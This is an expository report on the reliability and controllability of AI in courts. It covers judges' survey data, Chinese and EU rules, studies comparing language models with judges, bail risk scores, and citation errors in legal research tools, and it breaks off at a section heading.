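# Making AI reliable and controllable in judicial decisions: technical methods and their limits

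## What courts use AI for, and what reliable and controllable mean

In adjudication, a court decides a legal dispute or a criminal charge. It finds the facts, applies the law to them and gives reasons for the result. Judges in several countries now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work, mostly to search the law, summarise files and draft text. Some criminal courts also receive a computed estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. Researchers are also testing whether AI could decide whole cases.

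A method that is good enough for helping a judge may fall well short for deciding a case. A judge who doubts an AI summary can check it against the case file. If the system's answer is the judgment, an error affects the losing party with nobody to catch it, at least until an appeal. So it matters which step of a case a system is used for, and whether it prepares that step or completes it.

### The steps of a case

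Law students learn to break legal reasoning into issue, rule, application and conclusion (IRAC). In *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) use IRAC to classify the difficulties of using AI in a judge's work, but they concede that it has no step for finding the facts. A fuller list has five steps: finding the facts, choosing the rule, applying it, exercising discretion and giving reasons.

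Finding the facts means settling what happened from testimony, documents and forensic data. Linna and Linna make a strong case for treating this as a separate problem from legal reasoning. A system could contain every statute and judgment ever published and still have no information about where the defendant was on the night in question. When the evidence leaves a fact unproved, the court applies the burden of proof, the rule that determines which side then loses. A system that picked the more likely account in a criminal trial would convict people whom the law requires the court to acquit.

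To choose the rule, the court has to do more than search for it. It must use the version of the law that was in force when the events took place, rank a constitution above an ordinary statute, and notice when a special law (on consumers, say) displaces a general one. The court then applies the rule by deciding whether the facts fall under it. Where the rule leaves room, as with a sentencing range of two to five years or a standard such as "reasonableness", the judge has discretion, and two careful judges can lawfully differ. Finally, the court gives reasons so that the parties, the appeal courts and the public can check the other steps. A judge cannot opt out of any of these steps, and must still give the parties a judgment where the law has a gap.

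Courts already use AI in most of these steps, though usually in a peripheral role. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, feeds the filings in a case into a tool that returns a timeline and a list of each side's claims. Wu reports in the Washington Post article *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* that he may also ask it for questions to put to the lawyers and for weak points in the plaintiff's argument. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has it draft the ruling after he has made up his mind. The tool thus helps him arrange the evidence, test the application of the law and write up the reasons, but he weighs the evidence and decides the case himself.

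Rodriguez also tried something closer to fact-finding. After releasing his own order in one case, he had an AI tool draft findings of fact. *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, from Bloomberg Government, reports him saying that the parties could have had their answer in two months instead of ten. This estimate of speed comes from a single case. He also knew the right answer before he checked the draft, an advantage a judge would not have in a new case.

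### Three kinds of system

Behind the word "AI" stand three kinds of system that work in very different ways.

A risk score is a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. Developers collect a few features of past defendants, such as age, earlier convictions and missed hearings, and record whether the event happened. A computer then finds the weights that best fit this data. In logistic regression, a common method, the program adds up a new defendant's weighted features, z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and converts the total into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The court often sees only a band such as "low" or "high". The score reflects how people with similar records behaved. It involves no legal rule and no finding about the defendant beyond the features entered. Courts consult these scores mainly for discretionary decisions on bail or sentence.

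A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in answer to an input. It computes a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. No step in this process checks whether a cited case exists. Developers therefore often add retrieval, in which software first searches a collection of statutes and judgments for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. This lowers the risk of invented cases but does less to prevent other errors, such as a wrong account of what a real case decided.

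Writing legal rules as code is the oldest of the three ideas. Someone rewrites a legal rule in a language that a computer can reason with exactly, a step called formalisation. For example, the rule might be that if the tenant paid more than 30 days late and the landlord gave written notice, then the landlord may end the lease. A program called a solver then checks whether a conclusion follows logically from the formal rules and the facts. The same facts always give the same answer, and a reader can trace each step. But a person still has to enter the facts and decide whether a text message counts as written notice.

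### Two separate properties

A system is reliable when its outputs are correct, consistent and unbiased to a degree that someone has measured for the task at hand. Consistent means that like cases get like answers, and that the same case gets the same answer every time. Bias is a systematic shift in outputs linked to a characteristic, such as ethnicity, that should not affect the decision. Reliability has to be measured separately for each task, so a tool with an excellent record at finding precedents cannot be called reliable for setting damages until someone tests it on that.

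A system is controllable when the court can limit what it does, inspect how it works, reproduce a past output, override a result and stop the system. Linna and Linna count this kind of openness among the practical requirements of a fair trial, because an appeal court can review only the steps it can follow.

A system can be controllable without being reliable. Suppose a court's software contains a sentencing table, and the programmer typed 18 months in a row where the statute has 8. The court has complete control over the software. It can read the table, rerun any past case, overrule any result and switch the program off. Yet every defendant in that row still receives ten months too many until somebody compares the table with the statute. The error is harder to spot because the software applies it consistently, so comparing cases with each other won't reveal it.

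Suppose a court tests a vendor's language model on several hundred past cases and finds it right in nearly all of them. In June the vendor replaces the model with a newer one without telling anyone. The court had no say in the change and can no longer reproduce the answers it relied on in May. The new model may be just as accurate, but the court's lack of control has left it without grounds for believing so, because its tests covered only the old model.

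These failures need different remedies. Testing against known answers would have caught the typing error, but testing a system in spring, however thoroughly, does not protect a court if that system is replaced in June.

### What courts use today

The best figures on judges' use of AI come from the United States. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey sent in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. Of the 112 who replied, just over 60% had used at least one of twelve named AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most widely used tool was the AI research function of the legal database Westlaw, at 38.4%, ahead of ChatGPT at 28.6%.

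The answers by task show where in a case these judges let AI in:

| Task | Share of the 110 judges who answered |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing orders, opinions and other filed documents | 2.7% |
| Drafting orders, opinions and other filed documents | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

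The last line represents two judges. The tick box had no definition, so we don't know what they meant by it, and the figure cannot support a claim that American judges delegate judgments to machines. The research figure is more reliable, and it is consistent with judges' reports that staff in 39.8% of chambers used AI for legal research. The staff figure is probably too low, since several judges admitted that they did not know what their clerks were doing.

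It is less certain how well the results represent all federal judges. With this many responses, chance alone gives a margin of roughly nine percentage points either way. The 390 judges who did not respond are a bigger concern, because judges interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, or those who use it may have been less willing to admit it. If none of the 390 had ever used AI, users would make up about 14% of the sample. The true share is very likely higher, but the data do not establish that a majority of federal judges use AI. Rodriguez, one of the survey's authors, openly advocates careful use.

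Control over these tools lies mostly with each judge. A third of the respondents permit AI in their chambers, 20.4% formally forbid it, and 24.1% have no official policy. Nearly half (45.5%) said that their court administration had offered no training. According to one free-text answer, a law clerk finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write its own version. Ten of the eleven cases in that version were fake, and the judge never learned which tool the clerk had used.

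State courts are running more organised tests of AI. Los Angeles County Superior Court announced a pilot in March 2026 with Learned Hand, a start-up that builds an AI tool for judges. One of the judges testing it told Wu that she uses it as a research aid, for instance to find the controlling authorities in California. The company says that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court also use its product.

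In England the Ministry of Justice plans to give Crown Court judges AI assistants that summarise case material, research precedents and pick out cases that are ready for trial. *England*, a June 2026 article in Scottish Legal News, reports the plan and the ministry's assurance that AI would play no part in judicial decisions. Picking out the cases that are ready does influence who waits for a trial and for how long, although it is not a decision on guilt.

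India's government described two AI tools to parliament in July 2026, both still in pilot testing. According to *AI Legal Research Assistant Piloted to Aid Judges in India* (IANS, 2026), one helps judges with legal research and the other transcribes and translates the orders they dictate. The Supreme Court and the High Courts set the policies for the tools' use.

All these pilots use AI in the helping role, as all their sponsors stress. None of the announcements gave an error rate, so nobody outside the projects can yet tell whether the tools are reliable, by the definition above, for the tasks courts are giving them.

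### The Chinese opinion of 2022

China's highest court has gone furthest in planning AI for every stage of a case, and also laid down one of the plainest limits. In the Supreme People's Court's *关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见* (2022), an opinion on regulating and strengthening the use of AI in the courts, it set out five principles:

- **Safety and legality.** Courts may not use AI that breaks the law, and the systems must protect state secrets, data and privacy.
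- **Fairness.** Products must be free of discrimination and bias, and flaws in data or models must not affect the fairness of a trial or its outcome.
- **Assistance.** AI supports the judge and may never replace the judge.
- **Transparency.** Those responsible must be able to review how a system collects data, reads legal language and reaches its suggestions, in a form that they can explain, test and verify. Courts must also state a product's limits in terms that users understand.
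- **Public order and good morals.** The use of AI may not offend public morality or harm the public interest.

Under the third principle, however advanced the technology becomes, judicial personnel make every ruling and bear responsibility for it, and AI results serve only as reference. Users may decline an AI system's help or stop using it at any time. The second principle requires reliability as defined above, and the third and fourth require control.

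The intended uses include guidance on evidence, automatic delivery of relevant statutes and similar cases, and help with drafting and checking judgments. The court also wanted software that warns when a ruling deviates from the usual outcome in such cases, which it classed as judicial management. These warnings are in tension with the third principle. A judge remains free to depart from the machine's suggestion, but if doing so triggers an alert to a supervisor, that could discourage the judge from departing. It would take a study of judges' behaviour to find out whether they give way.

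The court set targets for 2025 and 2030, and the opinion is best read as a plan. It contains no figures on how many Chinese courts use each of these tools or how well the tools work.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turns similar aims into binding duties, though these are not yet in force. It places the heaviest obligations on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists these systems, including those meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts (European Union, 2024). Legal research, the most common use among American judges, would therefore count as high-risk if a European court did it with AI that interprets what it finds.

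The boundary of the high-risk class is still under discussion. In May 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for comment, and several law firms have analysed them. Cuatrecasas notes that tools lawyers use for their own clients fall outside the class, because a lawyer does not act on behalf of the court. According to Addleshaw Goddard, keeping a human in the loop does not take a system out of the class, since the system's purpose stays the same. Article 6(3) exempts systems that do not materially influence the outcome, and ADVANT Nctm gives sorting documents and supplying references to legislation as examples.

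That exception will matter a great deal in practice, and it is not easy to apply. A program that sorts the documents of a case by date looks preparatory. But many products also choose which events belong in the chronology, and that choice begins to shape the judge's understanding of what happened.

For systems inside the class, the act as adopted in 2024 imposes three sets of duties that bear directly on reliability and control:

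- **Accuracy (Article 15).** Providers, the firms that develop a system or put it on the market, must design it for an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance, and must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. The article gives no minimum figure.
- **Records (Article 12).** The system must automatically log events throughout its life. Providers and deployers (here, the courts) must as a rule keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An appeal can easily come later than that.
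- **Oversight (Article 14).** Providers must build the system so that the people in charge can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output and stop it. These people must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking.

Courts and their suppliers were to comply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were running late. Makers of systems already on the market by then need not comply unless they significantly change the design, but those that serve public authorities, which presumably include courts, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The grace period applies to a type and model of system, so a vendor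 that sells its first copy in November 2027 can keep supplying the same product to other courts for more than two and a half years before the duties apply. The article on the grace period does not define a significant change. The definition matters for products whose vendors replace the underlying language model every few months, because each replacement might count as a significant change and end the grace period.

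## When is an AI decision correct?

The EU's AI Act will require providers to declare how accurate their systems are. To measure accuracy, a developer runs the system on a set of cases and counts how often its output matches a reference decision, the answer treated as correct for that case. The resulting percentage therefore depends on where the reference decisions came from as well as on the system.

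Developers take the answers they treat as correct from what a court decided, what experts say the law requires, or what later happened to the person. These can conflict in a single case. Suppose a judge detains a man charged with burglary until his trial. Three law professors read the file and agree that the statute required his release. An appeal court releases him after two weeks, and he then fails to appear for trial. A program that recommended detention was right by the first judge's order and by the man's later conduct, but wrong by the professors' reading of the statute. The court decisions also conflict with each other, because the appeal court reversed the judge's order.

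Which answer to use depends on what the system is used for. A lawyer advising a client on whether to sue wants to know what the court will probably do, including any mistakes it may make. A system that decides the case needs a better standard, because otherwise it would repeat those mistakes. The third kind of answer, which comes from later events, does not exist for many disputes, such as one over who is entitled to a strip of land.

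### What a court decided

Past judgments are the easiest reference decisions to obtain, because courts have already written thousands of them. In judgment prediction, a developer gives a program many case descriptions, each paired with the judge's decision. The program finds which features go with which result and applies the pattern to new cases. Galli and Sartor, in *AI Approaches to Predictive Justice* (2023), stress that such a system predicts what judges might do, not what the correct decision is. If the judges of a district wrongly refuse a certain type of claim, a program that predicts refusal is scored as correct.

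Early systems needed a lot of manual work. HYPO, a program for trade secret disputes, compared a new case with precedents for which experts had listed the factors favoring each side. Galli and Sartor note that making these lists took a long time and that the experts' biases could affect them. Programs that learn directly from the text of judgments don't need such lists.

The best-known early attempt is *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras and colleagues, 2016), which used 584 cases from the court that hears complaints against states under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court had found a violation in half of them. The program counted words, short phrases and groups of related words in the judgments. A statistical method called a support vector machine then gave each a weight to separate violations from non-violations as cleanly as possible.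 Without any representation of a legal rule, the program matched the court in 79% of cases on average, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The court's account of the facts was especially useful for the prediction. Facts should drive the result, but the court also writes this account after it knows the outcome. A court that has concluded that police beat a man in custody will probably describe the medical report at length, while one that has concluded he failed to prove it may focus on the gaps in his story. A program can pick up this difference in emphasis and "predict" a decision that has already influenced the text. The 79% figure alone does not show how much of the program's success came from such hints.

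A fairer test uses only documents that exist before the judgment. Medvedeva and colleagues moved in that direction in 2021 with a study of applications still pending in Strasbourg. The restriction matters for any system meant to decide cases, because when a court has to decide, nobody has yet written the judgment's statement of facts, and the parties still dispute what belongs in it.

The problem remains with language models. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on recent Strasbourg cases about freedom of expression. The model received the facts and the relevant national law from the judgment itself, about 5,000 words on average, and a list of the precedents the court had cited in its reasoning. That list may hint at the result too. The researchers chose judgments published from April 2025 onwards because models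 in early trials had memorised well-known older cases. But GPT-5.4's training data runs to the end of August 2025, so roughly half of the cases could still have been in it.

The model received three sets of instructions. The first described only the task. The second added an expert's four-step test for these cases: whether the state interfered with free expression, whether the law allowed it, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. For the third, the model first worked out its own test from the court's official guide. Three senior law students then rated how thoroughly the model had carried out each step, with the court's reasoning for reference.

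| Instructions | Agreement with the court | Thoroughness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 82% | 3.95 |
| Expert's four-step test | 77% | 4.45 |
| Test derived from the official guide | 77% | 4.22 |
| Always answering "violation" | 77% | none |

The rule in the last row predicts a violation in every case, whatever the facts. The court had found a violation in 77% of the 22 cases, so GPT-5.4 beat this rule by at most one case. The 79% from 2016 and the 82% from 2026 are similar, but the baseline was 50% for the older program and 77% for the newer one. Reports of a court tool's accuracy should always include the score of the simplest possible rule on the same cases. A tool that leans towards the usual outcome will do worst in the unusual cases, here the five in which the state had lawfully restricted speech.

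A correct result also did not indicate better reasoning. The students rated the reasoning 4.27 on average when the model agreed with the court and 4.20 when it did not. A modest link could have gone undetected because there were so few cases and most ratings were near the top of the scale, but these results do not support using accuracy to measure the quality of reasoning.

*Tergek v Türkiye*, a case about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, illustrates the ratings. Under the expert's test, GPT-5.4 wrote that the evidence strongly supported a finding that the restriction was unlawful, but moved to the next step without deciding whether it was. It relied on a lower Turkish court whose view the Constitutional Court had overturned. It also missed the practical argument that persuaded the Strasbourg judges, that prison staff cannot check large piles of photocopies for hidden messages.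 But Raina and colleagues point out that the Strasbourg court knew from the parties' submissions that nobody disputed the restriction's legal basis, and the model never saw those submissions. So the court's own summary of the facts, which can reveal too much, can also omit information the decision depended on.

### What the law requires

Researchers can write an experimental case so that the law points to one answer, and then see who gives it. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago have twice tested a language model with an experiment that other researchers first ran on American federal judges.

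*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports an experiment in which judges decided an appeal in a war-crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The experiment varied whether a precedent favoured the defendant and whether the file portrayed him sympathetically. Each judge had 55 minutes to decide one of the four resulting versions. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character, but the precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the ruling under appeal differed by 45 percent between the sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and legal policy but not the defendant's character.

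Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same four versions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, and compared its decisions with those of 31 judges (Spamann and Klöhn report 32). The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, which was the reverse of the judges' pattern but matched that of law students. Posner and Saran then tried to make the model decide more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it explicitly to take sympathy into account. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, its responses mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant.

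Whether GPT-4o passed depends on the reference decision. It failed if the reference is what the judges did, but it did better than the judges if the reference is a rule that a defendant's likeability is irrelevant to the appeal. Posner and Saran lean towards the judges, arguing that if experienced judges are better at the job than students, a model that resembles students has a weakness. That argument holds only if the judges' departures from the law reflect wisdom. This is hard to accept because their written reasons did not mention likeability, and an appeal court cannot review a consideration that the judge never mentions. However, Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent as weak, so a judge who gave it little weight may have been right in law, and GPT-4o may have followed it too readily. The experiment had about eight judges for each version, which is too few to settle the matter.

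The second experiment has a clearer correct answer. It concerns choice of law, which determines which state's law a court should apply when a dispute touches several states. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a fictitious car accident case. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other state. Each judge was asked to imagine sitting in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a fixed rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a flexible standard, under which the judge looks for the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, here presumably the parties' shared home. The choice between Kansas and Nebraska law affected how much money the plaintiff could get. The researchers also varied which party the file made more sympathetic, so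 there were eight versions of the case.

In a follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran report that GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in these versions 100% of the time, compared with 52% for the judges. A database abstract of Klerman and Spamann's article puts the judges' compliance at about 77% under Wyoming's rule and below 50% under South Dakota's standard. Spamann and Klerman report that judges who were supposed to apply the flexible standard tended to fall back on the older place-of-accident rule. According to their 2021 working paper, many also awarded full compensation where the law seemed to require a cap. This time sympathy for a party had no detectable effect, so the war-crimes result does not establish that judges generally decide by sympathy.

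GPT-5's perfect score, against 52% for the judges, is good evidence that on this task it applies a stated rule more dependably than a judge working alone under time pressure. But the test covered eight versions of one problem, and the researchers supplied all the facts. The judges knew that a mistake would harm no party and that no appeal court would read their decision. Klerman and Spamann's working paper had also been public since 2021, so the problem and its solution may have been in GPT-5's training data.

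### Does the success carry over to discretion?

The answer key is less certain for South Dakota, which has a flexible standard, than for Wyoming, which has a fixed rule. Posner and Saran concede that a judge who departs from the apparent answer under a standard may be using the freedom it grants, so an "error" in their count could be a lawful decision. GPT-5's perfect score then means that it always gave the textbook answer, which is an advantage under a fixed rule but may not be under a standard.

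*The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, a study from Vanderbilt Law School, asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract when a better deal comes along and the other side would be fully compensated. The study collected 158,388 answers. In the basic version of the question, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9% of cases. The question concerns advice to a party, so the figures don't show how either system would decide a lawsuit. But GPT-5, which had a perfect score in choice of law, was just as uniform on a question that scholars have argued about for decades. Uniform answers are therefore evidence of correctness only where someone has independently established the correct answer.

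The meaning of ordinary words raises the same difficulty. In an April 2026 lecture covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described a federal appeals judge who had asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The reference decision here could be how most people understand the word. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) made comparisons of this sort and found that the models' readings were unstable and differed from human judgments.

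Discretionary decisions need a different test, because a statute that sets a range allows more than one lawful sentence. Scoring a model by its distance from the sentence the court imposed, as with the sentencing errors in the JudiFair study of Chinese criminal cases, counts every lawful difference between two judges as a mistake. A better test checks whether the sentence lies within the range, whether the system took account of the legally relevant factors, and whether an irrelevant fact changed the result. GPT-4o passed the last of these checks in the war-crimes case. Its failure to give sympathy any weight when told to suggests that it might do badly on the second in a case where the law calls for mercy, but Posner and Saran did not test that.

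### Who grades the reasoning?

If several results are acceptable, somebody has to read the reasons. Expert reading is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a second language model to grade them. The second model may overlook the same problems as the model it is grading.

Raina and colleagues checked this in their Strasbourg study. Three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) marked GPT-5.4's reasoning under the same instructions as the three law students. The researchers measured agreement within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. On thoroughness, alpha was 0.41 among the AI graders and only 0.09 among the students. Yet each AI grader's marks correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The researchers conclude that the AI graders consistently follow a pattern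 of their own and cannot replace human graders. On conciseness, however, the AI graders agreed slightly less than the students, with an alpha of 0.08 compared with 0.11.

The conclusion is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The students' marks were within one point of each other 87% of the time. Their alpha is low largely because nearly all the marks were fours and fives, so much of the agreement would be expected by chance. Small differences between fours and fives are also an unreliable standard for judging the AI graders. By the usual formula for averaged ratings, even an ideal grader would be expected to reach a correlation of only about 0.5 with the mean of three such students. A result of 0.33 is therefore less poor than it would be if a correlation of 1 were achievable. The AI graders also ranked the three sets of instructions in the same order as the students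 did. The study does establish that agreement among AI graders doesn't prove they are right.

AI graders do better when the question is narrower. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on long research tasks, the graders marked each requirement on a list as met or not. GPT-5.4's agreement with human experts was 0.715 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. It marked 66.3% of the requirements as met, and the majority of experts marked 67.7% as met. Such a list breaks a vague question about quality into points that a grader can look up, and invented citations are the easiest to check.

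A grader that makes few errors on single items can still fail many correct answers. The Claude and Gemini graders in that test wrongly failed about three items for every one they wrongly passed, and an answer counted as correct only if it passed every item. If a grader wrongly fails 3% of sound items, a flawless answer with 20 items will pass only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). A court comparing two products could then choose the one whose style the grader fails less often.

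Written solutions to German law problems fall in between. *BenGER* (2026) tested statistically whether an AI grader could replace each of five human graders. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 met the standard for replacing three of the five, which was enough to pass. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met it for two and DeepSeek V4 Pro for one. Most of these comparisons involved fewer than 20 solutions. A court that buys a tool because of its results on AI-graded tests should therefore ask how the AI grader compared with lawyers on the same kind of task.

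### What later happened to the person

Risk scores can be checked against whether the defendant appeared in court, rather than against the opinion of a judge or professor. This outcome seems more objective, but no one can observe it if the court detains the defendant.

Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants on bail, and 12 of those 60 fail to appear in court, a rate of 20%. Nobody knows how many of the other 40 would have failed to appear, because they were in jail. If the judge had released all 100, the rate could have been anywhere from 12%, if all 40 had appeared, to 52%, if none of them had.

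A program trained on the 60 released defendants learns only from people the judge chose to release, and the data may not record all of her reasons. She may have jailed defendants who told her in court that they planned to leave the state, and released others with identical records who had brought their families along. The training data contain only the records and good outcomes of those she released, so the program rates both kinds of defendant as safe. Testing it on released defendants would not expose this mistake.

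Courts cannot observe whether jailed defendants would have failed to appear if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) offers a partial solution, using data on arrests in New York City. The city assigns cases to judges more or less at random, but some judges release far more people than others. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and 12 fail to appear, while a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants. From the lenient judge's 80, the program picks the 20 with the highest predicted risk, and the researchers treat them as if they had been jailed. That leaves 60, the same number as the strict judge released. All 60 were actually released, so the records include whether each one appeared. If only 8 failed to appear, the program chose better than the strict judge. In the real data, the program did better than the stricter judges.

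This comparison can test decisions to jail more defendants, but not decisions to release people whom even the lenient judges jailed. For those releases, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records, and examined how far the results would change if the jailed defendants were riskier than their records indicated. Their simulations suggested that the program could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the jail population by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. The second figure depends more heavily on the estimates because it involves releasing people whom judges had detained.

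Both figures also depend on the assumption that missing a court date is the outcome that matters. New York's law at the time required judges to consider only the risk of flight, so New York was an unusually good place for the study. Elsewhere a judge may also have to consider danger to a witness, or what detention would do to a defendant's children. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledged that a program can appear to beat judges because it is designed for one aim while judges have several. Even a perfect forecast would not settle the legal question, because someone must still decide how high a risk justifies jailing a person who has not been convicted. A judge who releases a defendant with a 30% risk of not appearing may have applied the law correctly even if the defendant then fails to appear.

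## Tying answers to real legal sources

A judgment can reach the right result and still cite a case that does not exist or that held the opposite of what is claimed. A language model used for research or drafting must therefore cite statutes and earlier decisions accurately, and without outside documents it often fails to. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations in the responses. Around 25% were false with the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% with the best models of mid-2024, and 6.57% with GPT-5.1 from late 2025. These rates count only cases that do not exist and citations that lead to a different case from the one named.

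False citations also keep reaching the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. Of these matters, 1,264 date from 2026.

### From a question to a cited answer

The standard remedy is retrieval, which gives the model documents to work from. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) examined retrieval tools from the two dominant American legal databases, LexisNexis and Westlaw. Its examples show several ways the six-step retrieval process fails.

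1. Software splits every judgment and statute into passages. If the cut falls between a rule and its exception, the model may later receive the rule alone. In a small test on contracts by Tilwani, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSymbolic AI for Legal AI-TRISM*, one system's accuracy rose from 52% to 64% when the passages grew from 128 to 512 tokens (words or parts of words).
2. The software searches for passages that match the question. Many systems turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. But similar language can have a different legal meaning. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term.
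3. The software ranks the matches. A ranking by similarity alone ignores whether a supreme court or a trial court wrote the passage, and whether it is still the law.
4. The software adds the top passages to the model's input. If it adds too few, the decisive case may be missing. If it adds too many, irrelevant ones can distract the model.
5. The model writes the answer, and may misread what it received. Westlaw's tool credited a court with recognising players' property rights in a computer game, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant.
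6. The system attaches citations, either during the writing or afterwards. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool added them afterwards and held back cases marked as overruled, because it sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case with no citation at all. The reader then has no link to follow for the very statements most likely to be wrong.

### Four errors in one draft

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation can still fail to support the statement it is cited for. Whether it does support the statement depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the stage of the proceedings, and omitting an authority can matter as much as citing one.

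Suppose a dog bites a delivery driver at a gate with a warning sign, and she sues the owner. The state and all the cases in this example are imaginary. A research tool drafts this paragraph for the judge:

> The owner of a dog is liable for a bite even if the dog has never bitten anyone before (Adler v. Moss, 2019). "A warning sign does not reduce the owner's liability" (Baker v. Hill, 2015). The victim can recover lost wages without medical evidence (Carr v. Dunn, 2008). She receives full damages even if she ignored a sign (Ellis v. Ford, 2012).

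No court ever decided Adler v. Moss. Baker v. Hill is real and contains the quoted words, but they come from the victim's argument, which the court rejected. Carr v. Dunn did allow lost wages without medical evidence, until the state's supreme court overruled it in 2016. Citing a valid case from a neighbouring state as if it were binding would be the same kind of error.

The last sentence describes Ellis v. Ford correctly, and the case is still good law. But the draft leaves out Grant v. Hale (2022), in which another appeal court of the same rank halved the damages of a victim who had ignored a sign. The judgment in Grant does not mention Ellis.

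### What each check catches

A database lookup searches for the citation and compares the case name. Quotation matching searches the cited judgment for the quoted words. A support test compares the cited passage with the claim made about it. A check of later treatment uses a citator, such as Westlaw's KeyCite, which records how later courts have treated a case and flags it if it has been overruled. Someone has to repeat this check just before the new judgment is issued, because the law may have changed since the draft.

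| Check | Adler (invented) | Baker (misdescribed) | Carr (overruled) | Grant (left out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database lookup | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Quotation matching | No quotation to match | Missed, because the words are in the judgment | No quotation to match | Missed |
| Support test | No text to test | Caught, if the test notices who is speaking | Missed | Missed |
| Later treatment | No case to look up | Missed | Caught | Missed, because Grant does not cite Ellis |

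A valid case from the wrong state would pass all four checks unless the software also compares the deciding court with a list of courts whose decisions bind the judge.

The support test is the hardest of the four to automate. *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic* (Wang and Gilpin, 2026) defines support strictly. A passage P supports a claim H only if P cannot be true while H is false (in symbols, P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable). "Owners are liable if their dog has bitten before" does not support "owners are liable for a first bite", because the first could be true and the second false.

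Wang and Gilpin applied this definition to contract examples that legally trained people had already labelled. Many claims changed from "supported" to neither supported nor contradicted, because the original labels relied on background knowledge that a lawyer could reasonably use but the text did not contain. The five language models they tested mostly erred by finding support where the text gave none. A strict test will therefore flag sound legal reasoning as unsupported, while a language model used as a looser test will tend to approve claims the text does not support.

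Liu and colleagues measured how well AI systems check citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 AI-written summaries of what courts had held. GPT-5 with search tools found 84.4% of the errors. It caught 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented cases, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbering.

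However, only 40.8% of GPT-5's alarms pointed to a real error. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, raised far fewer false alarms (76.1% of its alarms were right) but found only 62.8% of the errors. Errors are presumably rarer in ordinary court papers than in the test, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. The test included no overruled cases and no omissions, and CourtListener, the free database used for the test, does not show whether a case is still good law.

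### The Stanford study of 2024

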